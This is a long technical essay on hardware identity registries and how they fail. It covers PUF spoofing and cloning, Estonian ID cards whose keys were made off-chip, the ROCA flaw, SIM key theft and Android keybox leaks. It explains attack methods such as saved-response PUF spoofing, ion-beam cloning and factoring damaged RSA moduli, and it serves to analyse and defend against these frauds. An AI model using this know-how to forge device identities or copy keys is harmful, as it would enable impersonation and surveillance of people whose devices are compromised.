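A log of the challenges used in enrollment would help a chip's owner deceive an inspector. Suppose the inspector enrolls 10,000 challenges out of 2^64 and keeps the list secret. The owner reads the log, applies the same challenges to the genuine PUF and saves the responses. At 64 bits per challenge and 128 per response, the list takes up 240 kilobytes, which fits in a cheap controller. The controller can then pass any check drawn from the inspector's list using the saved responses, even though the PUF is genuine and nobody can predict its other responses.

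Rührmair and van Dijk also sketch PUFs that transmit their challenges by radio, change their responses after a set time, or return responses chosen by an outsider. Their main results concern more ambitious uses than identification, such as exchanging secret keys between parties who have never met. Every protocol of this kind that they examined failed, either against bad PUFs or against an attacker who had access to an honest PUF more than once. Most of these attacks fell outside the conditions under which the designers had claimed security, but one protocol failed even under those conditions.

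They say much less about identification and think bad PUFs matter less there, though they note that a manufacturer who can simulate a PUF can later impersonate the device. When a PUF only stores a key, they argue, the manufacturer usually reads that key during set-up, so users already have to trust it. That is a fair reason to set the problem aside if the attacker is a thief, but a registry meant to catch a dishonest manufacturer can't depend on that trust.

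Rührmair and van Dijk reject an obvious remedy, in which a trusted authority measures each PUF and distributes a list of its responses as a certificate. They object that calling an authority every time defeats the purpose of using a PUF, but this matters little here because a registry is a central authority anyway. Their other objection still applies. The list identifies the device but does not rule out added hardware, since a logger attached after certification leaves every response unchanged.

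They therefore called for "certifiable" PUFs, whose holder could verify without outside help that the device is genuine and unaltered, and said that nobody had yet proposed a way to build one. Other cryptographers tried to design protocols that would tolerate malicious PUFs. *On the Security of PUF Protocols under Bad PUFs and PUFs-inside-PUFs Attacks* (Rührmair, 2016) showed that one such protocol, published in 2014, is vulnerable to a cheat who hides one PUF inside another. A registered chip can therefore contain exactly the fingerprint that the registry's operator enrolled, surrounded by circuitry that the operator never saw.

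### Cloning an honest chip

Even if the foundry and the enrollment operator are honest, a registry entry matches only one chip only if nobody can make a second chip with the same responses. Yadav and colleagues state that not even the original manufacturer can make such a copy, and that opening a chip to measure its PUF destroys the structures that produce the response. Experiments have contradicted both claims for SRAM PUFs, but Yadav and colleagues use a different type.

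In *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions* (2013), Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues reported building a physical copy of an SRAM PUF as a test case. They first determined the value each memory cell in the target settled to at power-up. They then altered the memory cells of a second chip with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and deposits material on a microscopic scale. When challenged, the copy gave the same response as the original. Slides for a related talk, *Invasive PUF Analysis* (Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues, 2013), show that the team worked from the back of the chip to trim or disconnect individual transistors, and that the memory remained fully functional.

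Reading a PUF's response turned out to be easier than the theory suggested. Nedospasov and colleagues heated individual transistors with a laser, which produces a tiny voltage, and used the change in current through the chip to identify which cells held a 1. *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*, a follow-up by Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, notes that an attacker can remove as much as 99% of a device's thickness without changing the response. It attributes this to conflicting vendor requirements. Vendors select SRAM PUFs for stable responses under varying conditions, and a response that survives heat and age also tends to survive tampering.

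These experiments have limits. The cloned circuit was a proof of concept, and one of the chips the team read by laser was a microcontroller with 180-nanometre features, far coarser than those of a current AI accelerator. Each copy also takes laboratory work on an individual chip. Later work by Cook, Thompson and Tripp suggests that a cloner does not always need an ion beam. They describe copying a ring-oscillator PUF, which compares the speeds of small loops of circuitry, by deliberately ageing selected parts of a reprogrammable chip.

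A dishonest foundry that read the memory during testing has little need for a physical clone. It can instead store the values in a table inside a dummy chip. A physical clone becomes useful when the inspector opens the package, because it contains real memory cells rather than a table.

### Measuring again and opening chips

A buyer who distrusts the factory's record has three possible checks, which detect different frauds. The buyer can measure each chip on arrival. Buyers or inspectors can also open some chips and look at the circuit, or have an independent party do the enrollment.

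| Fraud | Buyer measures again | Examiner opens a random sample | Independent party enrolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry holds another chip's response | Finds it | Misses it | Prevents it |
| Factory kept the responses | Helps only with new challenges to a strong PUF | Misses it | Helps if the factory could not read them earlier |
| Cipher in place of the PUF | Misses it | May find it | Misses it |
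| Hidden challenge log | Misses it | May find it | Misses it |
| Clone of an honest chip | Misses it | Finds it only by opening the clone | Misses it |

Measuring a chip again works well against clerical fraud. If a test house files chip H's response under chip D, an honest buyer who measures D will find that roughly half the bits differ from the record. New challenges also make a factory's saved list of responses useless, provided the PUF is strong and the factory did not collect enough responses to build a model. An SRAM PUF has no new challenges to apply, so the buyer reads the same bits the factory did and learns nothing about who else has them. As with Caliptra chips that their owner enrolls, an inspector gains little if the company under inspection does the second measurement.

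Only inspecting the inside of the chip can show that a cipher has replaced the PUF. Rührmair and van Dijk warn that this destroys the chip and may still fail, because cheats would learn to disguise the circuit. The examiner also needs the original drawings for comparison. How many chips to open depends on how many the foundry altered. If every accelerator in a shipment of 10,000 contains the cipher, opening one is enough, provided the examiner recognises it. If only 20 do, opening 300 at random destroys 300 working accelerators and still has about a 54% chance (roughly 0.97^20) of missing all 20.

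However, it is hard for the foundry to alter only 20 chips, because it prints every chip from the same set of masks, the templates for the circuit. It would need either a second set of masks, which is expensive, or a hidden cipher built into all 10,000 chips and switched on in 20. With the hidden cipher, an examiner could find the dormant circuit in any chip. Random sampling is therefore better at catching design changes than the chance of drawing one of the 20 would suggest, as long as the examiner picks the chips after delivery and the foundry cannot supply clean ones for examination.

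If an independent party measures the chips, the test house cannot write false entries in the registry. It also cannot read the chips' responses if each chip encrypts them to that party's public key, as in COMA. But if the manufacturer has substituted a keyed cipher for the PUF, the party will measure the cipher as if it were a real PUF, then register and endorse it. Nuclear inspectors run a similar risk when the owner of a warhead supplies the reference object. The party also holds a database of responses, and anyone who stole it could impersonate every chip in it. The party can avoid this risk by having each chip derive a key pair from its PUF and registering only the public key.

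Independent enrollment and random opening cover most of the frauds in the table. They do not cover a foundry that reads a genuine SRAM PUF before the independent party measures it. The circuit matches the drawings and the new measurement is accurate, but the foundry has a copy of the response that is as good as the one in the registry.

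## Estonian identity cards whose keys were made outside the chip

Estonia's identity card contains a chip with two private keys. Cardholders use one to log in to banks and government services and the other to make legally binding digital signatures. They can also use the card to vote online. For each key, a certificate authority signs a certificate that links the matching public key to the holder's name. Anyone could look up these certificates in a public repository, so the repository was a registry of cards with public keys as the reference values.

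The state's contract with the card's manufacturer, Gemalto, required every card to generate its own private keys and never release them. Arnis Parsovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, discovered from the certificates alone that some keys had been generated outside the chip. Parsovs (2020) reports in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card* that Gemalto generated these keys and in several cases loaded copies of the same key into different people's cards. A separate manufacturing fault put corrupted public keys into certificates, which in one case led to the full recovery of a private key.

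Two people whose cards hold the same key can impersonate each other. Suppose Mari and Jaan have such cards. Mari signs a contract with her own card and PIN, but attaches Jaan's certificate. The signature fits the public key in that certificate, so anyone who checks it will conclude that Jaan signed.

### What a public key reveals

The affected cards used RSA, an encryption method based on large prime numbers. As Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* explains, the key generator picks two secret primes, *p* and *q*, and multiplies them:

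*N* = *p* × *q*

The product *N*, called the modulus, is public. Anyone who can split it back into *p* and *q* can calculate the private key, but nobody knows how to do this in a realistic time for a well-made 2,048-bit modulus.

The simplest test is to sort all the moduli and look for duplicates. There are more than 10^300 primes of the right size, so two cards that generate their primes at random will practically never produce the same pair. According to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*, matching public keys on two cards first made Parsovs suspect that the keys came from outside the chips.

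A match could also come from a chip with a bad source of randomness. *Factoring RSA keys from certified smart cards* reports that an attacker could efficiently factor at least 184 keys from Taiwan's national certificate database, although the cards themselves had generated them. Of these, 103 shared a prime with another key. If *N*₁ = *p* × *q*₁ and *N*₂ = *p* × *q*₂, the greatest common divisor of the two moduli is *p*, and dividing each modulus by *p* gives its other prime. Duplicates therefore show that the keys are faulty, but showing where the keys came from takes other evidence.

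That evidence comes from small differences in how programs search for primes. If a software library always sets the two highest bits of each prime to 1, each prime is at least three quarters of 2^1024, and *N* is at least 9/16 of 2^2048. A smart card that starts its search a little lower, at 2^1024/√2, will produce a modulus below that minimum about 4.4% of the time. A modulus below the minimum therefore can't have come from the library. Either method could easily produce a single modulus above it, but if 100 keys from the same batch are all above it, the card's method is an unlikely source, because it would produce such a batch only about 1% of the time.

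*Breaking the Estonian ID card revisited* (Švenda, 2025) describes such profiles, built from more than 60 million key pairs and covering 22 software libraries and 16 smart cards. The biases are small but enough to attribute a public key to a particular library. In slides on the same method, Matyas (2023) labels the Estonian keys found by Parsovs as "Not generated on chip".

An attacker can try to factor a corrupted modulus directly, because a damaged *N* is rarely the product of two large primes. For example, flipping one bit of the toy modulus 10,403 (101 × 103) can produce 10,401 (3 × 3,467), whose factor 3 is easy to find by trial division. With a full-size modulus, the attacker divides out the small and medium-sized factors and hopes that what is left is prime. If a damaged 2,048-bit modulus behaves like a random odd number, this works about one time in nine for someone who can find factors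 of up to 40 digits.

An attacker who has all the factors of the damaged modulus can use the usual RSA formula to compute a matching private key. The genuine card still holds the key for the original modulus, so anyone who checks signatures against the card's certificate in the registry will reject the card's signatures and accept the attacker's.

### Fifteen months to confirm it

In February 2017, Parsovs took his analysis to the Information System Authority (RIA), the agency responsible for the card's digital functions. Postimees reports that RIA did not accept his claim on his word alone. That summer the agency learned of a larger flaw in newer cards, and it dealt with that flaw before asking Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company, to check his claim. Researchers from Cybernetica and the University of Tartu concluded that the keys of 74,581 cards were made outside the chip. Arne Ansper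 of Cybernetica called the chance that the cards had generated these keys themselves "microscopic".

Postimees says the verification took nearly 18 months, but its own dates and those in the official notice suggest about 15, from February 2017 to May 2018. The notice, ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, shows that the problem arose when cards were renewed. The affected identity cards dated from 2011 to October 2014 and were renewed at police service points between July 2012 and July 2017, using the manufacturer's application. Only about 12,500 of them were still valid at the time of the notice. The state revoked the certificates of these remaining cards from 1 June 2018. They made up about one in six of all the cards whose keys were made outside the chip.

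Ansper guessed that Gemalto generated the keys outside the chip to save time. A chip can take minutes to find its primes, and a faster external computer would have shortened the queue at the police counter. He had no evidence that anyone had stolen a key, but he doubted that any investigation could settle the question. ID.ee reports no known misuse and treats all earlier signatures and votes as valid. The lack of known misuse offers limited reassurance, because a signature made with a copied key is identical to one made with the card.

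### What the auditors checked

The practice continued for about five years, and no audit discovered it. The Police and Border Guard Board, which issues the cards, later reviewed its service and found that it had not known where the keys came from, even though its staff had been renewing the cards. Whichever device generated the keys, a clerk or auditor at the counter would have seen a card go into a reader and come out with new certificates.

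Margus Arm of RIA told the journalist Airika Harrik that an audit checks whether a process meets its requirements and cannot find a fault in the requirements themselves. That is a fair description of audits, but it does not explain this failure well, because the contract soundly required that keys be generated on the chip. An auditor could have tested compliance by logging the messages between the computer and the card during a renewal, or by running Parsovs's analysis on the resulting certificates.

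Certification that covered only the card could not have caught the problem either, because a laboratory can establish that a chip generates good keys but cannot prevent a computer at a service point from loading different ones. Parsovs told Harrik that security certification of the Estonian card platforms had been "just a formality", which let the parties introduce new cards quickly and miss flaws.

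Švenda describes incentives that weaken certification even when the laboratory examines the right thing. The laboratory has expertise and equipment but too little time, and it wants to keep the vendor as a customer. The buyer does not know what the laboratory tested. Outside researchers have more time but little access. When Švenda considered an independent analysis of a later Estonian card, design files and source code were unavailable, and getting samples would have required signing an agreement that barred publication. The certificate repository was valuable partly because researchers could study it without anyone's permission.

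### The claim against Gemalto

Gemalto denied violating the contract. Postimees' *Cyber-lollygagging cost the state millions* reports that by the summer of 2018 the two sides were close to settling all their disputes. Under the settlement, the police board would drop its claim over the keys made outside the chip, and Gemalto would pay around €1.5 million towards the cost of the larger 2017 flaw.

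Instead, the board went to court. ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto* reports that it demanded €152 million as a contractual penalty for the keys generated outside the chip. The article reports more than 700,000 affected cards, which is close to the figure for the 2017 flaw and about ten times the 74,581 that Cybernetica confirmed. Using Cybernetica's count, the penalty comes to about €2,000 per card. The total was nearly four times the contract's value, which Postimees gives as €40 million. Gemalto again denied breaching its obligations and later filed its own suit.

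In February 2021 the parties settled their litigation, and Gemalto agreed to pay €2.2 million, about 1.4% of the penalty the board had sought. The settlement did not determine whether Gemalto had broken the contract. By then Gemalto was part of Thales, a French defence and technology group. In June 2026, Biometric Update's *Thales develops upgradeable eID for Estonia* reported that Thales was supplying the country's new identity cards under an eight-year agreement. This history would do little to deter a manufacturer considering a similar shortcut.

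### What a careful manufacturer could hide

Parsovs could detect keys made outside the chip because they had been made carelessly. Loading one key into two cards left duplicates, and using a program that generated keys differently from the chip left a statistical trace. A manufacturer that wanted to keep secret copies could avoid both mistakes by running the chip's own prime-finding method on an outside computer with a good source of randomness. The resulting public keys would be indistinguishable from those generated on the card.

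The manufacturer could also generate the keys on the chip, as the rule requires, and still copy them by using predictable random numbers or software that releases the private key, as with OpenTitan's chips. The certificate would then contain a public key that was generated on the chip, and nothing in it would show that the private key had been copied.

The search also covers only certificates in the repository. If an insider obtained a certificate and kept it out of the repository, an outsider could not analyse it. A clean result would therefore show that the published keys lack certain known faults, not that the registry is correct or complete.

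Parsovs told Harrik that he would prefer a technical solution that stays secure "even if the ID card manufacturer is malicious". He suggested threshold cryptography, which divides a private key into shares so that no device can sign alone. The card could hold one share and a server the other, with each generating its own. A manufacturer that copied the card's share would still need the server for every signature. Estonia already has a service that divides keys between a phone and a server. Parsovs thought the idea needed much more research for identity cards, and it would also stop people from signing whenever the server was down.

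### When public keys became dangerous to publish

The larger flaw affected about 750,000 newer cards, which did generate their own keys. Their Infineon chips sped up the search for primes by considering only numbers of one form:

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here *M* is the product of the first 126 primes, from 2 to 701, and "mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*. Only *k* and *a* vary. Researchers including Švenda published the weakness in 2017, and it became known as ROCA.

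This form is detectable in the public key. Because both primes follow it, dividing *N* by any of those 126 small primes leaves the same remainder as some power of 65,537. For 11, the remainder can only be 1 or 10, while an ordinary RSA modulus has ten possible remainders. For 37, there are three possibilities instead of 36. About one in 60 ordinary keys passes both tests, and adding the other small primes makes it practically impossible for one to pass by chance.

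This pattern identified the chip, but it also helped an attacker find the private key. Trying every value of *a* would take about 2^254 attempts, but a method by the mathematician Don Coppersmith can factor *N* once the attacker knows about a quarter of its bits. The researchers could therefore replace *M* with one of its smaller divisors and reduce the search to about 2^34 candidates. Cybernetica estimates that breaking one 2,048-bit key would be expected to take 140 processor-years and cost about $1,000 in electricity. A thousand processors would need around seven weeks. The University of Tartu's *Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card* (2020) gives an average cost of $20,000 per key on rented computers.

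Breaking one key for every affected card would have cost about $15 billion, at $20,000 each, but an attacker targeting one minister or banker needed only that person's certificate, which anyone could look up in the repository by personal identification code. The government therefore temporarily closed the repository. *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card* (Schneier, 2017) quotes the head of RIA as saying that the agency restricted access "to prevent illegal use".

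Closing the repository gave the state more time but did not repair the keys. Anyone who had already downloaded the certificates still had them, and anyone checking a signature needs the signer's certificate. The state suspended the vulnerable certificates on 3 November 2017, and holders could update their cards remotely until the end of March 2018. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports about 330,000 updated cards in the first month.

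The team that found ROCA used keys it had generated on cards and tokens in its own laboratory. These were enough because every chip with that software had the flaw, so closing the Estonian repository earlier would not have prevented the discovery. Gemalto's generation of keys outside the chip affected only cards renewed at certain counters in certain years. Researchers could not have found this fault by testing sample chips they bought, and needed the record of cards in use.

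A registry could publish a hash of each public key instead of the key itself. Identical keys would have identical hashes, so anyone could still look for duplicates, but an attacker could not recover a weak modulus from its hash. The hashes would also hide the statistical traces and any corruption, so the public would have to rely on approved researchers with access to the full keys to look for those.

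Estonia's repair made some of this analysis impossible because the updated cards replaced RSA with elliptic-curve cryptography. In this system, a card multiplies a fixed point on a curve by its private number to get the public key, which looks random even if the program that chose the private number had a slight bias. Researchers could still detect two cards with the same key, but if a computer at a police counter generated a different key for every card, the public keys would no longer reveal it.

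## SIM cards and Android phones, from secret records to public keys

Estonia's repository held only public keys, so a thief who copied it still had to break each key. A leak of a mobile operator's SIM card records is more dangerous. A SIM is the chip that identifies a subscriber to the network, and it proves its identity with a secret number called the Ki. The operator holds the same number, so anyone who copies its records can impersonate the cards.

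The Register (2015) gives the length of the Ki as 128 bits, far too long to guess. When a phone joins a network, the network sends the card a random challenge, and both sides calculate

response = f(Ki, challenge)

session key = g(Ki, challenge)

The network accepts the card if the two responses match, and the session key then encrypts the subscriber's calls. The challenge travels unencrypted, so on an older 2G network, an eavesdropper who has the Ki can calculate the session key and decrypt calls recorded before the Ki was stolen. The eavesdropper could also load the Ki and the subscriber's number into a blank card and make calls in the subscriber's name.

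Operators rarely make their own SIM cards. The Intercept (2015) explains that they buy cards in bulk from "personalization" companies, which burn a secret key (Ki) into each card and send the operator a file of the keys for the whole batch. Each key is therefore stored on the card, the factory's computers and the operator's servers, and it usually travels from the factory to the operator over the internet. Gemalto, which also made Estonia's identity cards, was the largest of these companies and produced some 2 billion SIM cards a year.

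### The attack on Gemalto and its customers

The Intercept based its article on documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents describe an operation by the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, to collect Kis in bulk. GCHQ searched the emails of employees of SIM makers and operators for technical terms found in key files. According to a GCHQ document from 2010, many SIM makers sent these files by email or file transfer with weak encryption, and occasionally with none.

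In one two-week trial, GCHQ read the emails of 130 people and obtained nearly 8,000 keys that it could match to specific phones. In another, it obtained 85,000 keys from six email addresses. The method failed against Pakistani networks, which GCHQ thought might have adopted a safer way to transfer keys. A separate slide described malware on several of Gemalto's computers and claimed access to the company's "entire network", but it did not include the number of keys GCHQ took from Gemalto's own systems.

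Gemalto executive vice president Paul Beverly first said that the company's security team could find no trace of the hacks. Six days after the article appeared, Gemalto (2015) published fuller findings. It had found records of two sophisticated intrusions, which it had noticed at the time without identifying the attackers. In June 2010 someone tried to spy on the office network at a French site, and in July someone sent a customer malicious emails from faked Gemalto addresses. Gemalto did not confirm that the leaked documents were real, but assumed they were for its analysis.

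| Allegation | Gemalto's response |
|---|---|
| The NSA and GCHQ attacked Gemalto | "Probably happened" |
| They had access to its entire network | Admits intrusions into office networks, denies that anyone reached the networks that held keys |
| They intercepted key files on the way to operators | Accepts that this was the aim, but says only rare exceptions to its secure transfer system could have exposed its own files |
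| They took 300,000 keys from a Somali operator | Says it never sold cards to that operator |
| Stolen keys let them listen to calls | Accepts this for 2G, denies it for 3G and 4G |

Gemalto's best evidence comes from the leaked documents, where only 38 of the 1,719 listed key exchanges, about 2%, came from SIM suppliers. Most of the interceptions therefore probably happened elsewhere, although one exchange can contain the keys for a very large batch of cards. The company's denial that anyone reached the networks that held the keys is harder to assess, because it rests on Gemalto's own brief investigation of events more than four years old, and the suspected attackers were two of the world's most capable intelligence agencies.

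The claim about 3G and 4G is doubtful. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, told The Intercept that spies could get around 2G encryption without the keys but would need them against the stronger encryption of newer networks. In the standard 3G and 4G design, session keys still depend on the card's secret key and a challenge that anyone can overhear. The usual algorithm also needs a value chosen by the operator, but the SIM maker must put that on the card too. A thief who took both the secret key and the operator's value could calculate the session keys.

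If someone steals a SIM card's Ki, the registry is still accurate, but the key is no longer unique to that card, as with the accelerator's stolen key in the earlier example. An eavesdropper who only listens sends nothing to the network, so the operator sees no sign that someone else is using the key.

RSA, an American security company, lost similar data in 2011. Its SecurID token is a small fob that displays a new login code about once a minute. According to course slides from Boston University, the factory loads a random 128-bit seed into each token, and the code is a hash of the seed, the time and the token's serial number. The customer's login server performs the same calculation, so it needs a copy of the seed.

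In March 2011, RSA told customers in *Required Actions for SecurID Installations* that an attacker had extracted information about SecurID, but that it was confident the information did not allow a successful direct attack on them. In June it confirmed that attackers had used the information in an attempted attack on the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, according to IT Pro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). Lockheed replaced 45,000 tokens, and Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack* noted that RSA had still not said exactly what the thieves took. Ladkin (2021), in *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On*, summarises later Wired interviews in which people involved said that a Chinese state actor had stolen the seeds.

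### How Android's factory keys leaked

With a key pair, whoever checks a device needs only the public key. This removes the dangerous record only if the private key never exists outside the device, but for years the private keys of many Android phones were installed in the factory.

Android uses these keys for attestation. A bank may want evidence that its app's key is in the phone's secure hardware and that the phone started with approved software. The secure hardware signs a statement confirming both with an attestation key, and the bank follows a chain of certificates from that key to a Google root certificate. Anyone else who has the attestation key can sign the same statement about a modified phone.

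The factory supplied the key and its certificates in a file called a keybox. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that many manufacturers stored an encrypted keybox on each phone that only that phone's secure hardware could decrypt, so a copied file was useless elsewhere. But factory software commonly had a test mode that accepted unencrypted keys. Some manufacturers or their suppliers used unencrypted keyboxes outside testing, so anyone who could read such a phone's files could copy the key and load it into another device.

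Google's rules forbid unencrypted keyboxes on phones that customers buy. A-SIT Plus notes that fully automated checks for them are impractical, so Google relies partly on audits and the manufacturers' own assurances. A-SIT Plus also warns against assuming that every older phone is vulnerable, since many have properly encrypted keys.

Privacy rules made each leak worse. A different attestation key in every phone would have let apps track the phone, so Android required manufacturers to give up unique entries and share each key among many phones. If 100,000 phones share a key, a thief who extracts it from one of them can make any device look like a member of the group, and the signature doesn't show which phone the key came from. If Google revokes the key, all 100,000 phones fail the check.

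Google learns of leaks from researchers, keys posted online and unusual attestation data. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* says the company typically revokes a leaked key within several days of discovery, but may take longer if the revocation would affect many phones or if Google can safely give them new keys. Sellers offer leaked keyboxes to people who want a modified phone to pass as unmodified. According to community reports cited by A-SIT Plus, Google commonly revokes these keys within days or a couple of weeks once many people use them. A key that a thief uses rarely and never shares could keep working much longer.

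### Remote Key Provisioning

Google's replacement, Remote Key Provisioning (RKP), keeps private keys from the factory. *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) describes RKP as combining a public key collected at the factory with certificates delivered over the internet. The Android Open Source Project's design document, *Remote Provisioning HAL*, details the exchange with the server.

1. The phone's secure hardware generates a permanent key pair. The private key stays inside.
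2. The phone maker reads out the public key in the factory and uploads it to Google.
3. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the phone generates a fresh set of attestation key pairs and asks Google's server for a random challenge.
4. The secure hardware signs a request that contains the new public keys and the challenge. The challenge prevents an attacker from reusing an old request.
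5. The server traces the signature back to the public key from the factory. If the request is valid, it signs certificates for the new keys and returns them.
6. The phone gives each app a different attestation key. It repeats the process when certificates expire, generally after no more than two months, or when its supply runs low.

A thief who steals the list that the factory uploads gets no private keys, so the thief cannot impersonate a phone. Because the phones' certificates are short-lived, Google can respond to a flaw by withholding new ones from phones with compromised software until the owner installs a fix, whereas a factory key had to be revoked permanently.

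In the full design, the server can judge a phone's software because the permanent key starts a chain of further keys and certificates instead of signing requests directly. The phone derives the permanent key from a unique device secret in the hardware, and each link in the chain corresponds to a stage in starting the phone. The design follows DICE, an open standard in which a stage's identity depends on the code that has loaded so far.

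An earlier version of *Remote Provisioning HAL* also deals with test keys, which had caused the trouble with keyboxes. The phone labels keys it creates in test mode, and the server issues them certificates that do not lead to a trusted root. An engineer can test the whole procedure without creating a key that a bank would accept.

### Uploading every key or letting the maker sign

Google needs evidence that a permanent public key belongs to a phone. The Android design allows two methods and recommends the upload described above, in which the phone maker sends Google the public key of every device. In the other method, the maker signs a certificate for each public key and stores the certificate on the phone. Google then needs to know only the maker's own public key, and first learns of an individual phone when that phone asks for certificates.

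With signing, the maker doesn't have to upload every key straight away, which may suit a factory with a poor connection. But the factory again has a signing key, which the maker must keep in an HSM, as in an OpenTitan factory. Before accepting such a maker, the Android Open Source Project requires an audit of the factory's physical security, its signing system and its plans for responding to incidents. In the earlier version of the design, some server operators might require an audit, along with a promise to upload the keys eventually.

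Uploading needs protection too, since an intruder who can upload in the maker's name can add false entries. But uploading gives Google a total to compare with the number of phones built, as OpenTitan's registry does for the chip company. With signatures, Google would see false devices only when they requested certificates, among genuine phones starting up for the first time.

Under either arrangement, someone usually notices a missing entry. A phone whose key is neither on the list nor signed cannot get attestation certificates, and its owner will complain when the banking app doesn't work. Honest makers therefore want to fix omissions. But owners will complain only if they want the phone to identify itself, and a smuggler would not.

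### When the chip vendor keeps a record too

The phone maker is not the first company to handle the hardware. It usually buys the main processor from a chip vendor, which could record the public key before the chip reaches the phone factory. The Android design reaches this arrangement in three phases:

- In phase 1, the key sits in the trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that runs security software. A single certificate, signed by the key itself, accompanies it.
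- In phase 2, the key comes from a secret in the chip's fuses that only the first, unchangeable startup code can read. A flaw in later software then cannot expose it.
- In phase 3, the chip vendor extracts or certifies the public key in its own facilities, and the phone maker does the same in the phone factory.

The extra record makes it harder for a phone maker to invent a device. Suppose the vendor records keys for 1,000,000 chips that it sells to one maker, and the maker later uploads 990,050 keys, including 50 that the vendor never recorded. If Google required each key to appear in both records, it could refuse those 50. Comparing the records would also show that 10,000 chips had not turned up in phones. Most may be spares or rejects, but somebody could ask to see them.

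The second result requires the vendor to send Google a list, or at least a total. In the later version of the design, phase 3 depends on the vendor signing each key, and the signature accompanies the chip. Google could still refuse the 50 unknown keys because they would lack the vendor's signature. Without a list or total, it would not learn about the 10,000 missing chips.

Two records from separate companies are stronger evidence than two from the same company, as with the foundry and test house that enroll an OpenTitan chip. Even so, two accurate records could still mislead. A phone maker could mount genuine phone processors on bare boards in a rack, run approved software on them and upload their keys. The chip vendor's record would match the phone maker's because it describes only the chip, not the product around it.

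The tool that factories use to extract keys has one option to require certificates for the device key and another to allow or reject phase 1 chains, according to its change history as mirrored in OmniROM's *rkp_factory_extraction_lib.cpp*. A factory can therefore enforce the stricter phases, but this does not show how many phone makers use these options.

### The state of the change in 2026

The change took longer than Google first announced. RKP was optional in Android 12, and Bires said in March 2022 that Android 13 would require it. A-SIT Plus dates the requirement to Android 15. But according to Google's documentation, RKP is optional under the Android 15 policy and is the only method for phones that launch with Android 16. Google's account is probably right, because Google sets the policy.

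In February 2026 Google began issuing certificates under a new root, and phones with RKP were to use only that root from 10 April. According to Bayton, a guide to managing Android devices, that date has passed and the change covers most modern phones. Older phones cannot replace their factory keys and remain on the old root. A bank can therefore tell from the root whether an attestation relies on a factory key, but the buyer of an OpenTitan chip cannot tell this from the chip's certificate.

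The keybox problem will last as long as banks accept attestations from old phones. If a bank's app still accepts keys under the old root, a thief can use a leaked one without defeating the new system. A-SIT Plus considers it reasonable for services that need more assurance to prefer or require RKP, but a bank that required it would lock out customers with older phones, including those whose keys have never leaked.

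Google says that leaks of attestation keys affect only the older mechanism. That is plausible for leaks from factories, which no longer hold private keys. But an attacker might still break into the secure hardware of one phone and take its keys. Google seems to allow for this, because it notes that it can revoke an RKP key for a single device. Such a theft would be far less useful than a leaked keybox, since it would compromise only one phone, whose certificates would soon expire.

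### What the factory could still falsify

An employee at a phone factory could add keys held on a laptop to the day's upload. The test house did much the same in the OpenTitan example, but the factory employee wouldn't need a secret from the foundry. The laptop would later sign Google's challenge correctly and present a made-up certificate chain for approved startup software. Unless Google also requires the chip vendor's record, the server's cryptographic checks would give no grounds for rejecting the laptop.

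With RKP, a factory therefore no longer needs to keep the record secret, but it still has to prevent anyone from adding to it or altering it. Google may catch clumsy fraud by comparing totals, or by noticing that one permanent key is being used to request far more certificates than a phone would need. If Google discovers a false key, it can stop issuing certificates for it, and those already issued will expire within about two months, even if nobody checks the revocation list. The false OpenTitan certificates described earlier would remain valid until someone revoked them.

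The Android Open Source Project intends that no party outside the phone's secure components manage private keys, but the keys may be less private than that. A chip factory that generated the device secret itself could keep a copy, as it could with OpenTitan's injected secrets. Neither the chip vendor's record nor a comparison of totals would reveal the copy.

Outsiders have little chance of finding such faults. Parsovs could search Estonia's certificates for duplicate keys because anyone could look them up, but Google withholds the permanent keys from apps to protect phone owners.

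### Hiding which phone is which

A permanent key is an ideal tracking number, because the owner cannot change it and nobody else can imitate it without the private key. If every app received the phone's permanent public key, a dating app and a bank could compare their records and find that they had the same customer. Factory keys avoided this because thousands of phones shared the same key. RKP instead gives each app a different key and replaces the keys regularly, so one leak no longer puts thousands of phones at risk.

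Google's server still has to see the permanent key to decide whether to issue certificates. The earlier version of the design therefore splits the server into two parts. The phone puts its identity in an encrypted section of the request, together with a temporary key *k* signed by the permanent key. Outside that section it lists its new public keys, with a tag:

tag = MAC(*k*, new public keys)

One part of the server decrypts the identity, checks that the phone is on the list and passes *k* to the other part. The second part uses *k* to check the tag and then signs the new keys without receiving the phone's identity. The first part never receives the new keys.

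The design does not prevent Google from linking an attestation key to a particular phone, although Bires concludes that Google cannot do so. Google runs both parts, and if each kept a log of the temporary keys it handled, an employee with access to both logs could match the entries and identify the phone. The earlier version of *Remote Provisioning HAL* leaves it to the server's designer to prevent such abuse. The later version no longer describes the split, and has the secure hardware sign a request made from the new public keys and the challenge. Phone owners have to rely on Google to keep the two kinds of record apart.

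The separation also limits who can detect a copied phone identity. If two machines share one permanent key, they can present different attestation keys to different apps, and the apps cannot tell that both came from the same entry. Only the part of Google's server that handles permanent keys could detect that one phone appeared to be in two places.

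## Chips the foundry makes but does not report

Google and OpenTitan's chip companies can look for false registry entries by comparing totals, but the foundry usually supplies the number of chips made. If a foundry leaves some chips out of both the shipment and its production report, the totals still agree.

The simplest way to get unreported chips is to start more wafers than the customer ordered. A foundry can also report good dies as faulty and keep them, or sell faulty dies that it promised to destroy. *An On-Chip Dynamically Obfuscated Wrapper for Protecting Supply Chain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) lists both overproduction and the shipping of defective devices among the threats from an untrusted foundry. Faulty dies can be valuable because a large processor with one bad section may still work well with that section switched off.

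### Eighteen thousand missing chips

A foundry's yield is the share of its dies that work. *Hardware Metering* (2018), a set of lecture slides, notes that the foundry decides or predicts this figure, although it also holds the full design and communicates little with the design's owner. If it understates the yield, it can keep

unreported chips = wafers × dies per wafer × (true yield − reported yield)

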